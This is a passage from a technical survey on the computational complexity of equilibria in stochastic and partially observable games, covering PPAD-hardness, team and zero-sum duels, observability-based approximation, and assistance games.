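| The same, players take turns | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

With a finite horizon, one can work backwards as before, solving one small game for each state at each step. If the players take turns, only one person chooses in each of these games, so solving it means picking her best action.

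An example shows why stationary policies are harder. Two players share a tool, and rewards are discounted by a factor of ¾ per step. If player 1 keeps the tool for a step, she earns 1. If she sends it to player 2, player 2 earns 3. If player 2 keeps it for a step, she earns 1 and player 1 earns 3. If player 2 sends it back, neither earns anything. Working backwards requires comparing two numbers at each point (a derivation).

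| Steps left | Player 1, if she has the tool | Player 2, if she has the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps it | keeps it |
| 2 | sends it | keeps it |
| 3 | sends it | sends it |
| 4 | keeps it | sends it |

When the game has no last step and policies are stationary, backward induction has no starting point. If both players always keep the tool, player 1 would rather send it. If she always sends it, player 2 would rather send it back, and then player 1 would rather keep it. If player 1 always keeps it, player 2 would rather keep it too, which restarts the cycle. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends the tool with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends it with probability 5/12 (derived by following an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman). Each probability has to make the other player indifferent between keeping and sending, so the two must be solved for together.

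Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, so the problem is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than for a one-shot game. They also proved that it stays PPAD-hard when players take turns, even if each player controls a single state and receives nonzero rewards in at most four states. If each player receives rewards only in one state that she controls, always with the same sign, the turn-taking version can be solved in polynomial time by letting the players improve their policies in turn.

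The hard games of Jin and colleagues need many players. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves the same hardness with two players and a discount factor of ½. Its game represents a circuit. Each variable has a state in which one player chooses between two actions, and her probability of choosing the second represents the variable's value. Rewards and transitions give her a reason to choose a probability that satisfies the corresponding gate, so an equilibrium yields a solution of the circuit. Only one player acts in each state, so a shared signal has nothing to coordinate, and the game's coarse correlated equilibria are in effect its Nash equilibria. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore also PPAD-hard, although linear programming finds one easily in a one-shot game.

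The accuracy at which this theorem proves hardness depends on how equilibrium is defined. If no player may gain more than ε by deviating from any state, the problem is hard for some fixed ε. If the limit applies only to a player's average gain over the starting states, the proof for fixed ε needs the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. Without it, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness only for an ε inversely proportional to the number of states.

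Despite their result, some approximate equilibria of such games are not hard to find. If policies may depend on the step as well as the state, one can cut the game off after about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps and work backwards. In the tool game, 25 steps are enough for an error below 0.01 (a derivation). Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm for players who must learn an unknown game by playing it. The number of plays it needs grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, not with the number of joint actions.

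### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Two later papers sharpen the results for stationary policies. In *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie (2025) proved that finding even an exact stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD for two-player games in which players take turns, so the problem is PPAD-complete. It follows that if the numbers describing such a game are fractions, it has an equilibrium made up of fractions too. Daskalakis and colleagues had left ε unspecified, but Hansen and Nie showed that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006. A fast algorithm may still exist for many larger errors, including one percent.

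With three players, Hansen and Nie found games whose only stationary equilibrium contains irrational numbers. With four players, finding an exact stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given number. The two numbers may agree to a great many digits, and nobody knows whether this comparison problem is in NP. The exact complexity of finding an equilibrium with three or more players remains open.

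All these turn-based proofs rely on control passing between the players. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which both players affect the rewards but only one determines how the state changes, like a robot that operates all the equipment in a shared workshop. It proves that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete with two players and two actions each. In the game used for the proof, the player who doesn't control the state earns 1 whenever she matches the controller's action, while the controller's choice affects its own payoff mainly through the next state. Together, these incentives make the players solve a circuit even though their actions may be strongly correlated.

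As in the earlier work, the result for a fixed error holds outright if the condition applies at every state, and depends on "PCP for PPAD" if it applies on average. However, in single-controller games, simple learning rules find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently if the players may draw one random number at the start and use it to select a stationary policy for each of them. Farina and colleagues leave open whether efficient learning with stationary policies is possible in general games when each player only has to do as well as her best fixed stationary policy.

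### Good equilibria in lasting games

Cutting a game off after a fixed number of steps makes it possible to find an equilibrium, but it can miss the good ones. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) illustrates this with a game that continues only as long as both players cooperate. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 2/3, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 2/3) = 9 to each player. A player who defects gets 5 and the game ends, so cooperating forever is an equilibrium. If the game stops after a fixed number of steps, both players defect at the last step. At the step before, cooperating is worth 3 + 2/3 and defecting is worth 5, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so both defect at the first step and get 1, even if the limit is a million steps (a derivation).

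With a single decision maker, the loss from cutting off a long game shrinks towards zero the later the cutoff. Here it stays at 8 per player, unless players are willing to pass up small gains from defecting. If players cooperate throughout a 20-step game, each could gain only 2 · (2/3)¹⁹, or about 0.0009, by defecting at the last step instead (a derivation).

Gan and Majumdar's algorithm finds correlated equilibria with high welfare by tracking which payoffs a coordinator can promise the players. The coordinator recommends actions at each step. For every state, the algorithm stores a set of payoff lists, with one payoff per player, that she might be able to promise from there on. These sets start out too large. The algorithm then repeatedly removes every list that she could not deliver by recommending actions now and promising a list from the stored sets for the next step, while making every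 player prefer to obey. In the example, if she promises 10 each from the next step on, she can deliver at most 3 + (2/3) · 10 = 9.67 each now. This limit drops to 9.44 after a second round and falls towards 9. A promise of 9 each survives every round, because 3 + (2/3) · 9 = 9 and defecting yields only 5 (a derivation).

The algorithm finds an approximate correlated equilibrium, whose value is within ε of the best and in which no player can gain more than δ by disobeying. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game's tables and in (1/(εδ(1 − γ)))ⁿ⁺¹ for n players. If ε and δ are both 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the latter is 10⁹ for two players and 10³³ for ten (a derivation). Gan and Majumdar prove that if players must not gain anything by disobeying, finding a correlated equilibrium within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard. They can also make the running time polynomial in n when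 only a fixed number of players act at each step.

Good Nash equilibria are much harder to find in games that go on forever. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studies turn-based games without discounting, in which each player either wins or loses. It proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability 1. The question becomes decidable, though still NP-hard, if players must use stationary policies. The paper also points out that an earlier algorithm for finding an equilibrium may return one in which every player loses with probability 1, even when there is another in which every player wins with probability 1.

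For correlated equilibria, the main gap concerns games with many players that are described by a formula instead of a table of joint actions. For several kinds of these games, if they are one-shot, an algorithm can find some correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of players. Gan and Majumdar leave open whether the same is possible when the game continues over time and many players act at once.

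## How much harder does private information make conflict?

When players have different payoffs and different observations, the game is an unrestricted POSG. Team problems are the special case in which all players share a payoff, so some of the difficulty of team planning carries over to POSGs in general.

### What general games inherit from teams

In a common-payoff game, the best joint plan is also the best equilibrium. An algorithm that decides whether a POSG has a Nash equilibrium with welfare of at least K could therefore also decide whether a team of two can reach an expected reward of r. We would give each player the team's reward and set K to 2r. Randomised policies don't change the answer, because a randomised joint policy is an average of deterministic ones and cannot beat the best of them. Since the team question is NEXP-hard, we can derive that the question about good equilibria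 is NEXP-hard too, for any fixed number of players above one.

The same argument does not show that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is NEXP-hard. Suppose each player first chooses whether to play the tiling game or leave, and both get 0 if either leaves. As in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, both leaving is then always an equilibrium, while the best equilibrium gives each player 1 if a tiling exists and 0 if none does. An algorithm that only has to find some equilibrium can always return "both leave", whether or not a tiling exists (a derivation).

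A cleverer translation is unlikely to avoid this problem. Suppose every tiling puzzle could be turned into a two-player game in which any equilibrium reveals whether a tiling exists. An equilibrium always exists, and a computer can check one in exponential time, so the equilibrium would be a checkable proof of the answer whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Every problem in NEXP would then have checkable proofs for no-answers as well as yes-answers, which most theorists doubt (a derivation). Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is still hard, but for a different reason, which involves games of pure conflict.

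### Two teams against each other

Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one team has deterministic policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the other team does. They prove that this question is NEXP^NP-complete when the teams are of equal size and have at least two members each. The upper bound comes from the following procedure:

1. Guess a policy for every member of the first team. These policies are exponentially long.
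2. Build a larger game in which only the second team acts. Its states record the whole history of the original game, and its transition probabilities already include the first team's moves.
3. Ask the oracle whether the second team has a reply that leaves some member of the first team with an expected reward of zero or less.

In the larger game, every observation contains the player's history, so a reply is as short and as easy to check as a policy without memory. An NP oracle can therefore answer the question. The oracle is useful here because the question is exponentially long, and without it a computer would have to search through a doubly exponential number of replies.

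The hardness proof uses a two-stage tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether a board has a correct tiling whose last row cannot be the first row of any other correct tiling. For example, suppose the tiles are white, grey and black, tiles side by side must have the same colour, and each tile must be one shade darker than the tile above it. A two-by-two board then has two correct tilings, white over grey and grey over black. The grey row that ends the first tiling also starts the second. The black row that ends the second cannot start a correct tiling, because no tile is darker than black, so the answer is yes.

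In the game, the first team answers questions about the first board, and the second team answers questions about a board that is supposed to continue the first. The first team's reward is the sum of three parts if its own tiling is correct.

| What the second team does | First board | Second board | Matching rows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues the first team's tiling correctly | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
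| uses a correct tiling with a different first row | 1 | −1 | above 0 | above 0 |
| makes a mistake in its own tiling | 1 | above −1 | 0 or more | above 0 |

The first team therefore has a positive expected reward against every reply only if its last row cannot be continued. In the example, the second team can hold the first team to 0 if the first team answers "white over grey". If the first team answers "grey over black", the second team's best reply is to start with black. That reply fails two of the eight checks, the vertical ones, so the first team gets 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 (a derivation).

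Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, notes that in this contest the second team may sacrifice its own reward just to hurt the first. To rule this out, he asks whether the first team has policies that give it a positive reward against at least one reply, and against every reply that also gives the second team a positive reward. Allen claims that this problem is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, including one player against one.

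His upper bound follows the argument of Goldsmith and Mundhenk, but his hardness proof, which he gives in outline, has a gap (a derivation). Two opposing players each see a random cell and name a tile. Each gains 1 if the tiles are compatible and loses 1 if they are not. For the proof to work, the players must lose on average when no tiling exists. But on a five-by-five board, 520 of the 625 pairs of cells are neither equal nor adjacent, and for those pairs any two tiles count as compatible. Both players can therefore expect a positive reward without a correct tiling. A much larger penalty would fix this, but it would also force both players to answer from the same tiling, so the second player could not present a continuation of her own.

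It is easy to prove the weaker bound that Allen's question is NEXP-hard even with one player on each side. The ordinary question about a team is the special case in which the two opponents share a payoff (a derivation).

### One player against another

A two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss is easier than any of these contests, provided that the players may randomise. Such a game has a value, the expected reward that player 1 can guarantee herself and that player 2 can stop her from exceeding. When both players see the state, one can find the value by working backwards and solving a small linear program for each state and step. When they have private information, one can instead write the game out as a tree of everything that could happen, but this tree is exponentially larger than the game's tables.

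As Garrido-Merchán recounts, Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that a two-player zero-sum game tree with private information can be solved in time polynomial in its size if both players have perfect recall, that is, if they remember everything they have seen and done. The value of a two-player zero-sum POSG with a short horizon can therefore be computed in exponential time.

The usual method, which von Stengel developed, avoids listing whole policies. For each history h of player 1 and each action a, let x(h, a) be the product of the probabilities with which she chooses a and all her own earlier actions in h. For each h, these weights must add up, over the actions a, to the weight of the action that led to h, or to 1 at the start. If y is the corresponding list for player 2, then player 1's expected reward is

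V(x, y) = Σ over complete plays z of c(z) · r(z) · x(z) · y(z)

where c(z) is the probability of chance's moves in the play z, r(z) is player 1's total reward, and x(z) and y(z) are the weights of the players' last actions. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, each player has 699,050 weights, whereas her number of deterministic policies has 308 digits (derived by counting).

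The same formula describes a team of two with a common payoff. The team maximises V over both x and y, whereas in a duel player 1 maximises it over x and player 2 minimises it over y. If y is fixed, V is linear in x, and linear programming can solve the duel because player 2's best reply can be replaced by a set of linear conditions. The team's problem has no such form. A product of two quantities that both players are trying to make large can have many local peaks, so improving one player's policy at a time may end at a peak that isn't the highest (a derivation).

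Perfect recall matters for the same reason. Koller and Megiddo also proved that if a player may forget what she has seen, deciding what payoff she can guarantee is NP-hard in the size of the game tree. A team whose members cannot talk is like a single player who forgets, because each member may not know what the others have seen.

### Why a duel still takes exponential time

Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, study one-shot zero-sum games whose payoff table is too large to write down but is described by a small circuit. They give a short proof that computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-hard, a result they credit to earlier work. In their proof, one player must spread her probability evenly over the wires of a circuit and report the value each wire carries.

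Their idea also works for a POSG (a derivation). The memory of a computer that runs for 2ᵏ steps can be written as a grid, with one row for the memory after each step. Each symbol in the grid depends only on the three symbols nearest to it in the row above. Deciding whether the last row shows that the computer accepted its input is EXP-hard. In the game, player 1 names a cell and the symbol in it. Player 2, without seeing her choice, names a cell and one of four tests.

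| Test | Payoff to player 1 (0 if no case applies) |
|---|---|
| Balance | −1 if she named the tested cell, 1 if she named a neighbour that player 2 picked |
| Start | −1 if the tested cell is in the first row and she gave it a wrong symbol |
| Step | Player 2 guesses the three symbols above the tested cell. She gets −1 if she named one of those cells with the guessed symbol. If she named the tested cell, she gets 3 for the symbol that the guesses imply and 2 for any other. |
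| End | −1 if she gave the last cell a symbol that does not signal acceptance |

If the computer accepts, player 1 can pick a cell at random and report its true symbol, and she then at least breaks even against every test. If it does not accept, every strategy of hers loses to some test. To avoid losing to the balance, start and step tests, she must name every cell equally often, report the first row truthfully, and then report each later row truthfully. But a truthful report of the last cell loses to the end test. The value of the game is therefore at least 0 exactly when the computer accepts.

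The game needs few states because the players spell out their cells simultaneously, one binary digit each per step, and neither sees the other's digits. The game tracks only whether the two cells are equal or neighbouring, as in the tiling game. Zhang and Sandholm, in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, give a similar game that compares two k-digit numbers using a number of states proportional to k.

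With this lower bound, deciding whether the value of a two-player zero-sum POSG reaches K is EXP-complete. The proof only concerns the exact value, since a dishonest player 1 may lose by an exponentially small amount. Theorists often trace the lower bound to Feige and Kilian's work on refereed games, but their theorem doesn't carry over to POSGs without further work. In a refereed game, two opponents argue before a polynomial-time referee, who can remember polynomially many bits and so be in exponentially many states, while a POSG's tables list every state.

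Private information raises the complexity of the team problem from P to NEXP, but raises that of a two-player zero-sum game with randomised policies only to EXP. Because EXP is contained in NEXP, the zero-sum game is no harder than the team problem, and it is easier if the two classes differ.

Duels are still hard to solve in practice. The algorithm in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) reaches any desired accuracy in finite time, but its worst-case running time grows extremely fast, as with Dec-POMDPs. The growth is even worse for duels because the tree of possible futures branches infinitely.

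Zhang and Sandholm study a popular alternative called double oracle, which keeps a small set of policies for each player, solves the game restricted to those policies, adds each player's best reply to that solution, and repeats. In one of their games, each player secretly picks a number below 2ᵏ. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number, but the best reply to any lower number is the next one up. Starting from zero with k = 20, the algorithm adds more than a million numbers, one at a time, before it reaches that equilibrium.

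### The duel that Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open

The question about competing teams allows only deterministic policies, and this restriction changes the answer even in tiny games. Suppose player 1 hides a coin in one hand and player 2 guesses which. Player 1 earns 2 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. Any deterministic choice guarantees player 1 only −1, but choosing the hand by a coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5.

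Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the complexity of their question for one player against one opponent and for one player against a team. Allen reported in 2015 that both cases were still open, and no later paper seems to have settled them. He conjectured that both are NEXP-complete when all players have the same observations. Without that restriction, short arguments appear to settle both cases (derivations).

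With one player on each side, the question is in NEXP. Once we guess player 1's policy, player 2 faces a single-agent problem, and we can find her most damaging reply in exponential time by working backwards through her histories, so we don't need an oracle.

The question is also NEXP-hard. Suppose chance shows player 1 a random cell of a tiling board with N cells, and she names a tile. Player 2 does not see the cell. She picks two neighbouring cells and a forbidden pair of tiles for them. If player 1's cell is one of the two, she gets −1 if she named the forbidden tile for that cell and 3 if she named any other. Otherwise she gets 0. Her expected reward is 6/N if her policy uses neither forbidden tile in those places, 2/N if it uses one, and −2/N if it uses both. It is positive against every choice by player 2 exactly when her policy is a correct tiling. (If player 2 picks a pair that runs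 off the board, player 1 simply gets 1.)

If there are two kinds of tile and player 1 may randomise, she can name each kind half the time. Her expected payoff is then 2/N against every choice by player 2, even if no tiling exists. Neither side has a partner to coordinate with, so the game's NEXP-hardness comes from the ban on randomising.

If player 1 faces two opponents, they can either test her tiling in this way or present their own tiling that continues from her last row. If they present their own, she earns a reward only if it fails a check. She cannot tell which option they have chosen, so her expected reward is positive whatever they do exactly when her tiling is correct and nobody can continue it, as in the two-stage puzzle. The problem with one player against a team of two or more is therefore NEXP^NP-complete. The single player needs no teammate because the opponents can compare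 her answers across many possible plays of the game.

### When payoffs only partly conflict

Most games mix cooperation and conflict. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) collects and extends complexity results for such games when they are written out as trees and players have perfect recall. For two players, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in the size of the tree, and deciding whether there is one with welfare of at least K is NP-complete.

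For a short-horizon POSG, the tree is exponentially larger than the game's tables, so these upper bounds rise by an exponential. To answer the welfare question for two players, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess which actions each player uses after each history and which of them are best replies. The remaining conditions are linear in the weights x and y and in the players' payoffs, so linear programming can solve them in exponential time. The question is therefore in NEXP, and since it inherits NEXP-hardness, it is NEXP-complete (a derivation). This puts deciding whether two players with private information have a good equilibrium in the same complexity class as planning for a team. The two problems differ more in a one-step game with nothing hidden, where the best joint plan can be read off the payoff table but the question about good equilibria is NP-hard.

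Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is EXP-hard if the algorithm must also report the players' payoffs. This is because any equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives player 1 exactly the game's value, so the algorithm would also solve zero-sum games. An equilibrium can be guessed and checked in exponential time, but trying every possible guess takes doubly exponential time (a derivation). These bounds don't settle the exact complexity.

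With three players, the conditions for an equilibrium contain products of the other two players' probabilities, so they are no longer linear. Equilibria may also involve irrational probabilities, so a computer cannot always write one down exactly to check it. Cheval and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium of a game with three or more players is FIXP-complete in the size of the game tree. FIXP is the class of problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic. Hansen and Nie attribute the same result for one-shot games to Etessami and Yannakakis.

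Deciding whether a good equilibrium exists in a game with many players is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A computer can do that with polynomial memory, so it can solve the POSG version with exponential memory (a derivation). This is a weaker upper bound than NEXP, and nobody knows whether the problem requires more than NEXP.

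The problem stays hard when a shared device recommends actions, provided that the device does not learn what the players have seen. Any set of recommendations is then an average of joint plans, so in a common-payoff game the best correlated equilibrium is the best joint plan. Deciding whether a good correlated equilibrium exists is therefore NEXP-hard, unlike in one-shot games (a derivation).

Cheval and colleagues show that if the device recommends each action only when a player reaches that decision, the welfare question is NP-complete in the size of the tree, so for a POSG it is in NEXP. If the players receive their whole plans at the start, the question is PSPACE-hard in the size of the tree when the number of players can grow. This is because a player who sees her whole plan in advance learns more about the others' plans, and the device may have to mix over exponentially many plans to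 keep her from exploiting this.

The table lists the bounds for games whose horizon is shorter than their number of states. Bounds marked "Derived" come from an argument in this section.

| Setting | Question | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with a common payoff | Can it reach K? | NEXP-hard | NEXP |
| Two players, zero-sum, randomised | Is the value at least K? | EXP-hard (derived) | EXP |
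| One against one, deterministic | Can player 1 win against every reply? | NEXP-hard (derived) | NEXP (derived) |
| One against two or more, deterministic | The same | NEXP^NP-hard (derived) | NEXP^NP |
| Equal teams of two or more, deterministic | Can the first team win against every reply? | NEXP^NP-hard | NEXP^NP |
| Self-preserving teams of any size | Can the first team win whenever the second gains? | NEXP-hard (derived); Allen claims NEXP^NP-hard | NEXP^NP |
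| Two players, general-sum | Find some Nash equilibrium | EXP-hard (derived) | guess and check in exponential time (derived) |
| Two players, general-sum | Is there a Nash equilibrium with welfare K? | NEXP-hard (derived) | NEXP (derived) |
| Three or more players, general-sum | Is there a Nash equilibrium with welfare K? | NEXP-hard (derived) | exponential memory (derived) |
| Two or more players, step-by-step recommendations | Is there a correlated equilibrium with welfare K? | NEXP-hard (derived) | NEXP (derived) |

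## When can equilibria be approximated despite private information?

When players have private information, settling for an approximate solution instead of an exact one helps only if their observations are informative enough and the players share them in suitable ways. Most of the known conditions come from work on problems with a single decision maker.

### Approximation is hard even for one planner

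If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's theorem shows only that planning in POMDPs to within an exponentially small error is hard, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. They credit Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), among others, with proving that computing the best value to within a fixed error is PSPACE-hard too.

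A small example shows that finding a policy within a fixed error of the best can be intractable (a derivation). Chance picks one clause of a logical formula at random and hides it. The planner then sets the formula's variables one at a time and earns 1 at the end if the hidden clause holds. Her best expected reward is the largest share of clauses that can hold at once. For clauses with three variables, Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can hold at once. Finding a policy within 0.12 of the best is therefore NP-hard. For teams, approximation within a fixed error can even be NEXP-hard.

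The planner in this example never gets evidence about the hidden clause. Golowich and colleagues noticed the same feature in an older hardness proof and asked whether planning becomes easier if every observation carries some information.

### Informative observations

Their condition is called observability. A POMDP is observable with margin μ if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

Σₒ |Pr(o | b) − Pr(o | b′)| ≥ μ · Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

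Two different beliefs must therefore predict observation probabilities that differ by at least a fraction μ of the difference between the beliefs. In the door example, the rescuer's signal is right with probability 0.8. Certainty about the left door and certainty about the right door differ by 2, and the signal probabilities they predict differ by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the margin is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. The condition does not restrict how the state changes, which a designer often cannot control, though she may be able to install a better sensor.

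Golowich and colleagues prove that, under this condition, old history soon has little effect on a planner's belief. Suppose one planner starts from the correct belief, another starts from a uniform belief over S states, and both update on the same observations for t steps. On average, their beliefs differ by at most S(1 − μ⁴)ᵗ. With ten states, this bound falls below 0.01 after 50 steps if μ is 0.6, and after 7 steps if μ is 0.9 (calculated from the bound). A planner can therefore keep only a window of recent actions and observations, compute an approximate belief from it, and work backwards over all possible windows.

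With horizon T, A actions and O possible observations, the running time is T · (OA)^(C·log(ST/ε)/μ⁴), where C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time.

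Observations that separate every pair of states are not enough, because they may fail to separate mixtures of states. Suppose the state is a pair of bits, and the sensor reports one of them, chosen at random, along with its position. Any two states give different distributions of reports. But an even mix of 00 and 11 gives the same distribution as an even mix of 01 and 10, so the margin is zero (a derivation). Under the same hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues prove that planning with only pairwise separation can take exponential time.

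*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens the condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is correct with probability at least ρ in every state. The two-bit sensor is ½-decodable, because each report leaves two possible states. Every sensor with margin μ is (μ²/9)-decodable. Linear programming finds the largest ρ for a given sensor, whereas computing its largest margin is NP-hard.

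The planner never learns which of her guesses are right, but at least one of the last O(log(T/ε)/ρ) almost certainly is. If she knew which correct guess was the latest, she could compute her exact belief from what happened after it. She therefore keeps a window of that length and a probability distribution over how long ago the latest correct guess occurred. This works even when older history still affects her belief.

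The running time is again quasi-polynomial for fixed ρ, but far from practical. With the two-bit sensor, two actions, 100 steps, and an error of 1 out of a possible total reward of 99, the proof uses a window of 43 steps. It allows for about 10⁶⁴ different windows, compared with about 10⁸⁹ full histories (a derivation).

### Several players who share what they see

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, extend the window method to games. They assume that the players' observations, taken together, are observable with margin μ, so no single player needs to see much. They also assume that the players share information in a way that makes beliefs strategy-independent, the condition that Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues needed to solve games backwards. Five sharing arrangements satisfy this:

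- Full sharing: everyone sees all observations and actions.
- One-step delay: all observations and actions become common one step later.
- One-way delay: player 2 sees player 1's observations at once, and player 1 sees player 2's one step later.
- One controller: only player 1 affects the state. Player 2 sees her observations at once, while player 1 sees player 2's after d steps.
- No controller: nobody affects the state, and all observations become common after d steps.

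Sharing alone does not make the problem small. If players remember everything they have seen and done, the number of possible common histories at step t, multiplied by the number of possible private histories, is at least (OA)^(t−1), where O and A now count joint observations and joint actions. Sharing more makes the common part longer, and sharing less makes the private part longer. Liu and Zhang therefore shorten the common part:

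1. Keep only the last L steps of common information, with L proportional to log(ST/ε)/μ⁴.
2. For each possible window, start from a uniform belief about the state L steps ago and update it through the window. This gives approximate probabilities for the current state and everyone's private information.
3. Treat the windows as the states of a new game that everyone observes fully, in which each player's action is a prescription.
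4. Work backwards from the last step. For each window, find an approximate equilibrium of the one-step game in which the players choose prescriptions.
5. In the real game, have each player look up the current window and apply her prescription to her private information.

Step 4 is fast because each player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities in her own prescription. The solver can therefore work with one probability for each pair of private observation and action instead of listing every prescription.

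The running time is (OA)^(C·log(ST/ε)/μ⁴). If there is a delay d, it is added to the exponent. Since O and A count joint observations and actions, the time grows exponentially with the number of players. With two players who each have three actions and four observations, each extra step in the window multiplies the number of windows by 144 (a derivation).

The algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in zero-sum and common-payoff games. In general-sum games, it finds an ε-correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium can be hard to find even in a one-step game with no hidden information. The theorem does not bound the welfare of the equilibrium.

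For a team, an equilibrium may therefore be much worse than the best joint plan. Liu and Zhang prove that finding the best prescriptions for a single step is NP-hard even with two players. They can find a nearly best joint plan under four of the five arrangements, assuming in the last two that the team's reward is a sum of parts that each depend on one player's action. With a one-step delay for everyone, they also need the players' states, observations and rewards to separate.

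Dropping either assumption makes it PSPACE-hard to find an ε-Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, even in zero-sum and common-payoff games. The hardness already arises when player 2 has no decisions to make. If the players share everything but their observations need not be informative, player 1 can face any POMDP. If player 2 sees the whole state but never shares it, the joint observations are perfectly informative, yet player 1 can still face any POMDP (a derivation).

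### Learning from few samples

Liu and Zhang's method also works when the players have to learn the game's tables by playing. Both the number of plays and the computing time are then quasi-polynomial. Their algorithm separately estimates how likely each piece of private information is given the window, and how likely each next observation is given the players' actions, rather than trying every prescription.

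Liu, Szepesvári and Jin had earlier studied weakly revealing games. Their condition resembles joint observability but measures differences by Euclidean length. The difference between the observations that two beliefs predict must be at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the beliefs. When there are few players, their algorithm learns approximate Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria from a polynomial number of plays. But Liu and Zhang point out that this algorithm relies on a subroutine that no known method can carry out efficiently, so the computation can still take exponential time.

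With a single planner, Dobson and colleagues show that the Euclidean measure is too weak for the window method. They give a POMDP that satisfies a Euclidean version of observability with a fixed factor, but the planner needs a number of steps proportional to the number of states to forget a wrong starting belief. Their own method still handles this POMDP, because the Euclidean condition implies decodability.

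### Games without a last step

Discounted games with no last step raise a further problem, because private information can pile up forever. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, let players remember only the last ℓ steps of both common and private information. Beliefs must again be strategy-independent, and the game must forget in three ways:

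- The common belief computed from the last ℓ steps, with an arbitrary starting point, is off by at most f(ℓ).
- Dropping private information older than ℓ steps changes the probabilities of what becomes common next by at most g(ℓ).
- Each player's belief about the state and the others' recent private information, computed from the last ℓ steps, is off by at most h(ℓ).

All three bounds must shrink to zero as ℓ grows. If no reward exceeds R in size and γ is the discount factor, any Nash equilibrium of the shortened game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original one, where

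ε = 2R/(1 − γ)² · (4f(ℓ) + 4γg(ℓ) + h(ℓ))

In Sang and Maheshwari's example, one player controls a hidden global state and everyone sees a noisy public signal of it. Each of the other players has a private state, which chance redraws at every step. If the global state changes randomly enough, f and h shrink by a constant factor with each extra step of memory, and g is zero. If that factor is ½, R is 1 and γ is 0.9, then 14 steps of memory bring ε below 0.1, which is one percent of the largest possible total reward (a derivation).

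These conditions are demanding because the errors must be small after every possible history. Observability keeps errors small only on average, and Liu and Zhang note that a summary accurate for every history may have to be exponentially large even in observable problems.

The theorem also does not provide a fast algorithm, because it turns the original game into a fully observed one with no last step, where finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. The shortened game can also be enormous. If a player has two actions and learns one private bit per step, a 14-step window has 16,384 possible contents. A prescription assigns an action to each of them, so by direct calculation the number of prescriptions has 4,933 digits.

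### What an assistance game lacks

The table shows how these conditions fare in an assistance game with several humans whose private types never change (derivations).

| Result | Condition | Does the game satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, one planner | observations separate all beliefs | no, people can act alike whatever their types |
| Liu and Zhang, several players | joint observations separate all beliefs | yes |
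| | beliefs are strategy-independent | no |
| Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, learning from data | joint observations are weakly revealing | yes |
| Sang and Maheshwari, no last step | beliefs are strategy-independent | no |
| | the game forgets | no |

Each human sees her own type at every step and everyone sees the world state, so the players' observations together reveal the full state. Joint observability therefore holds with margin 1, and the learning result applies too. With few humans, the amount of data need not be the obstacle if the learner sees everyone's type during training.

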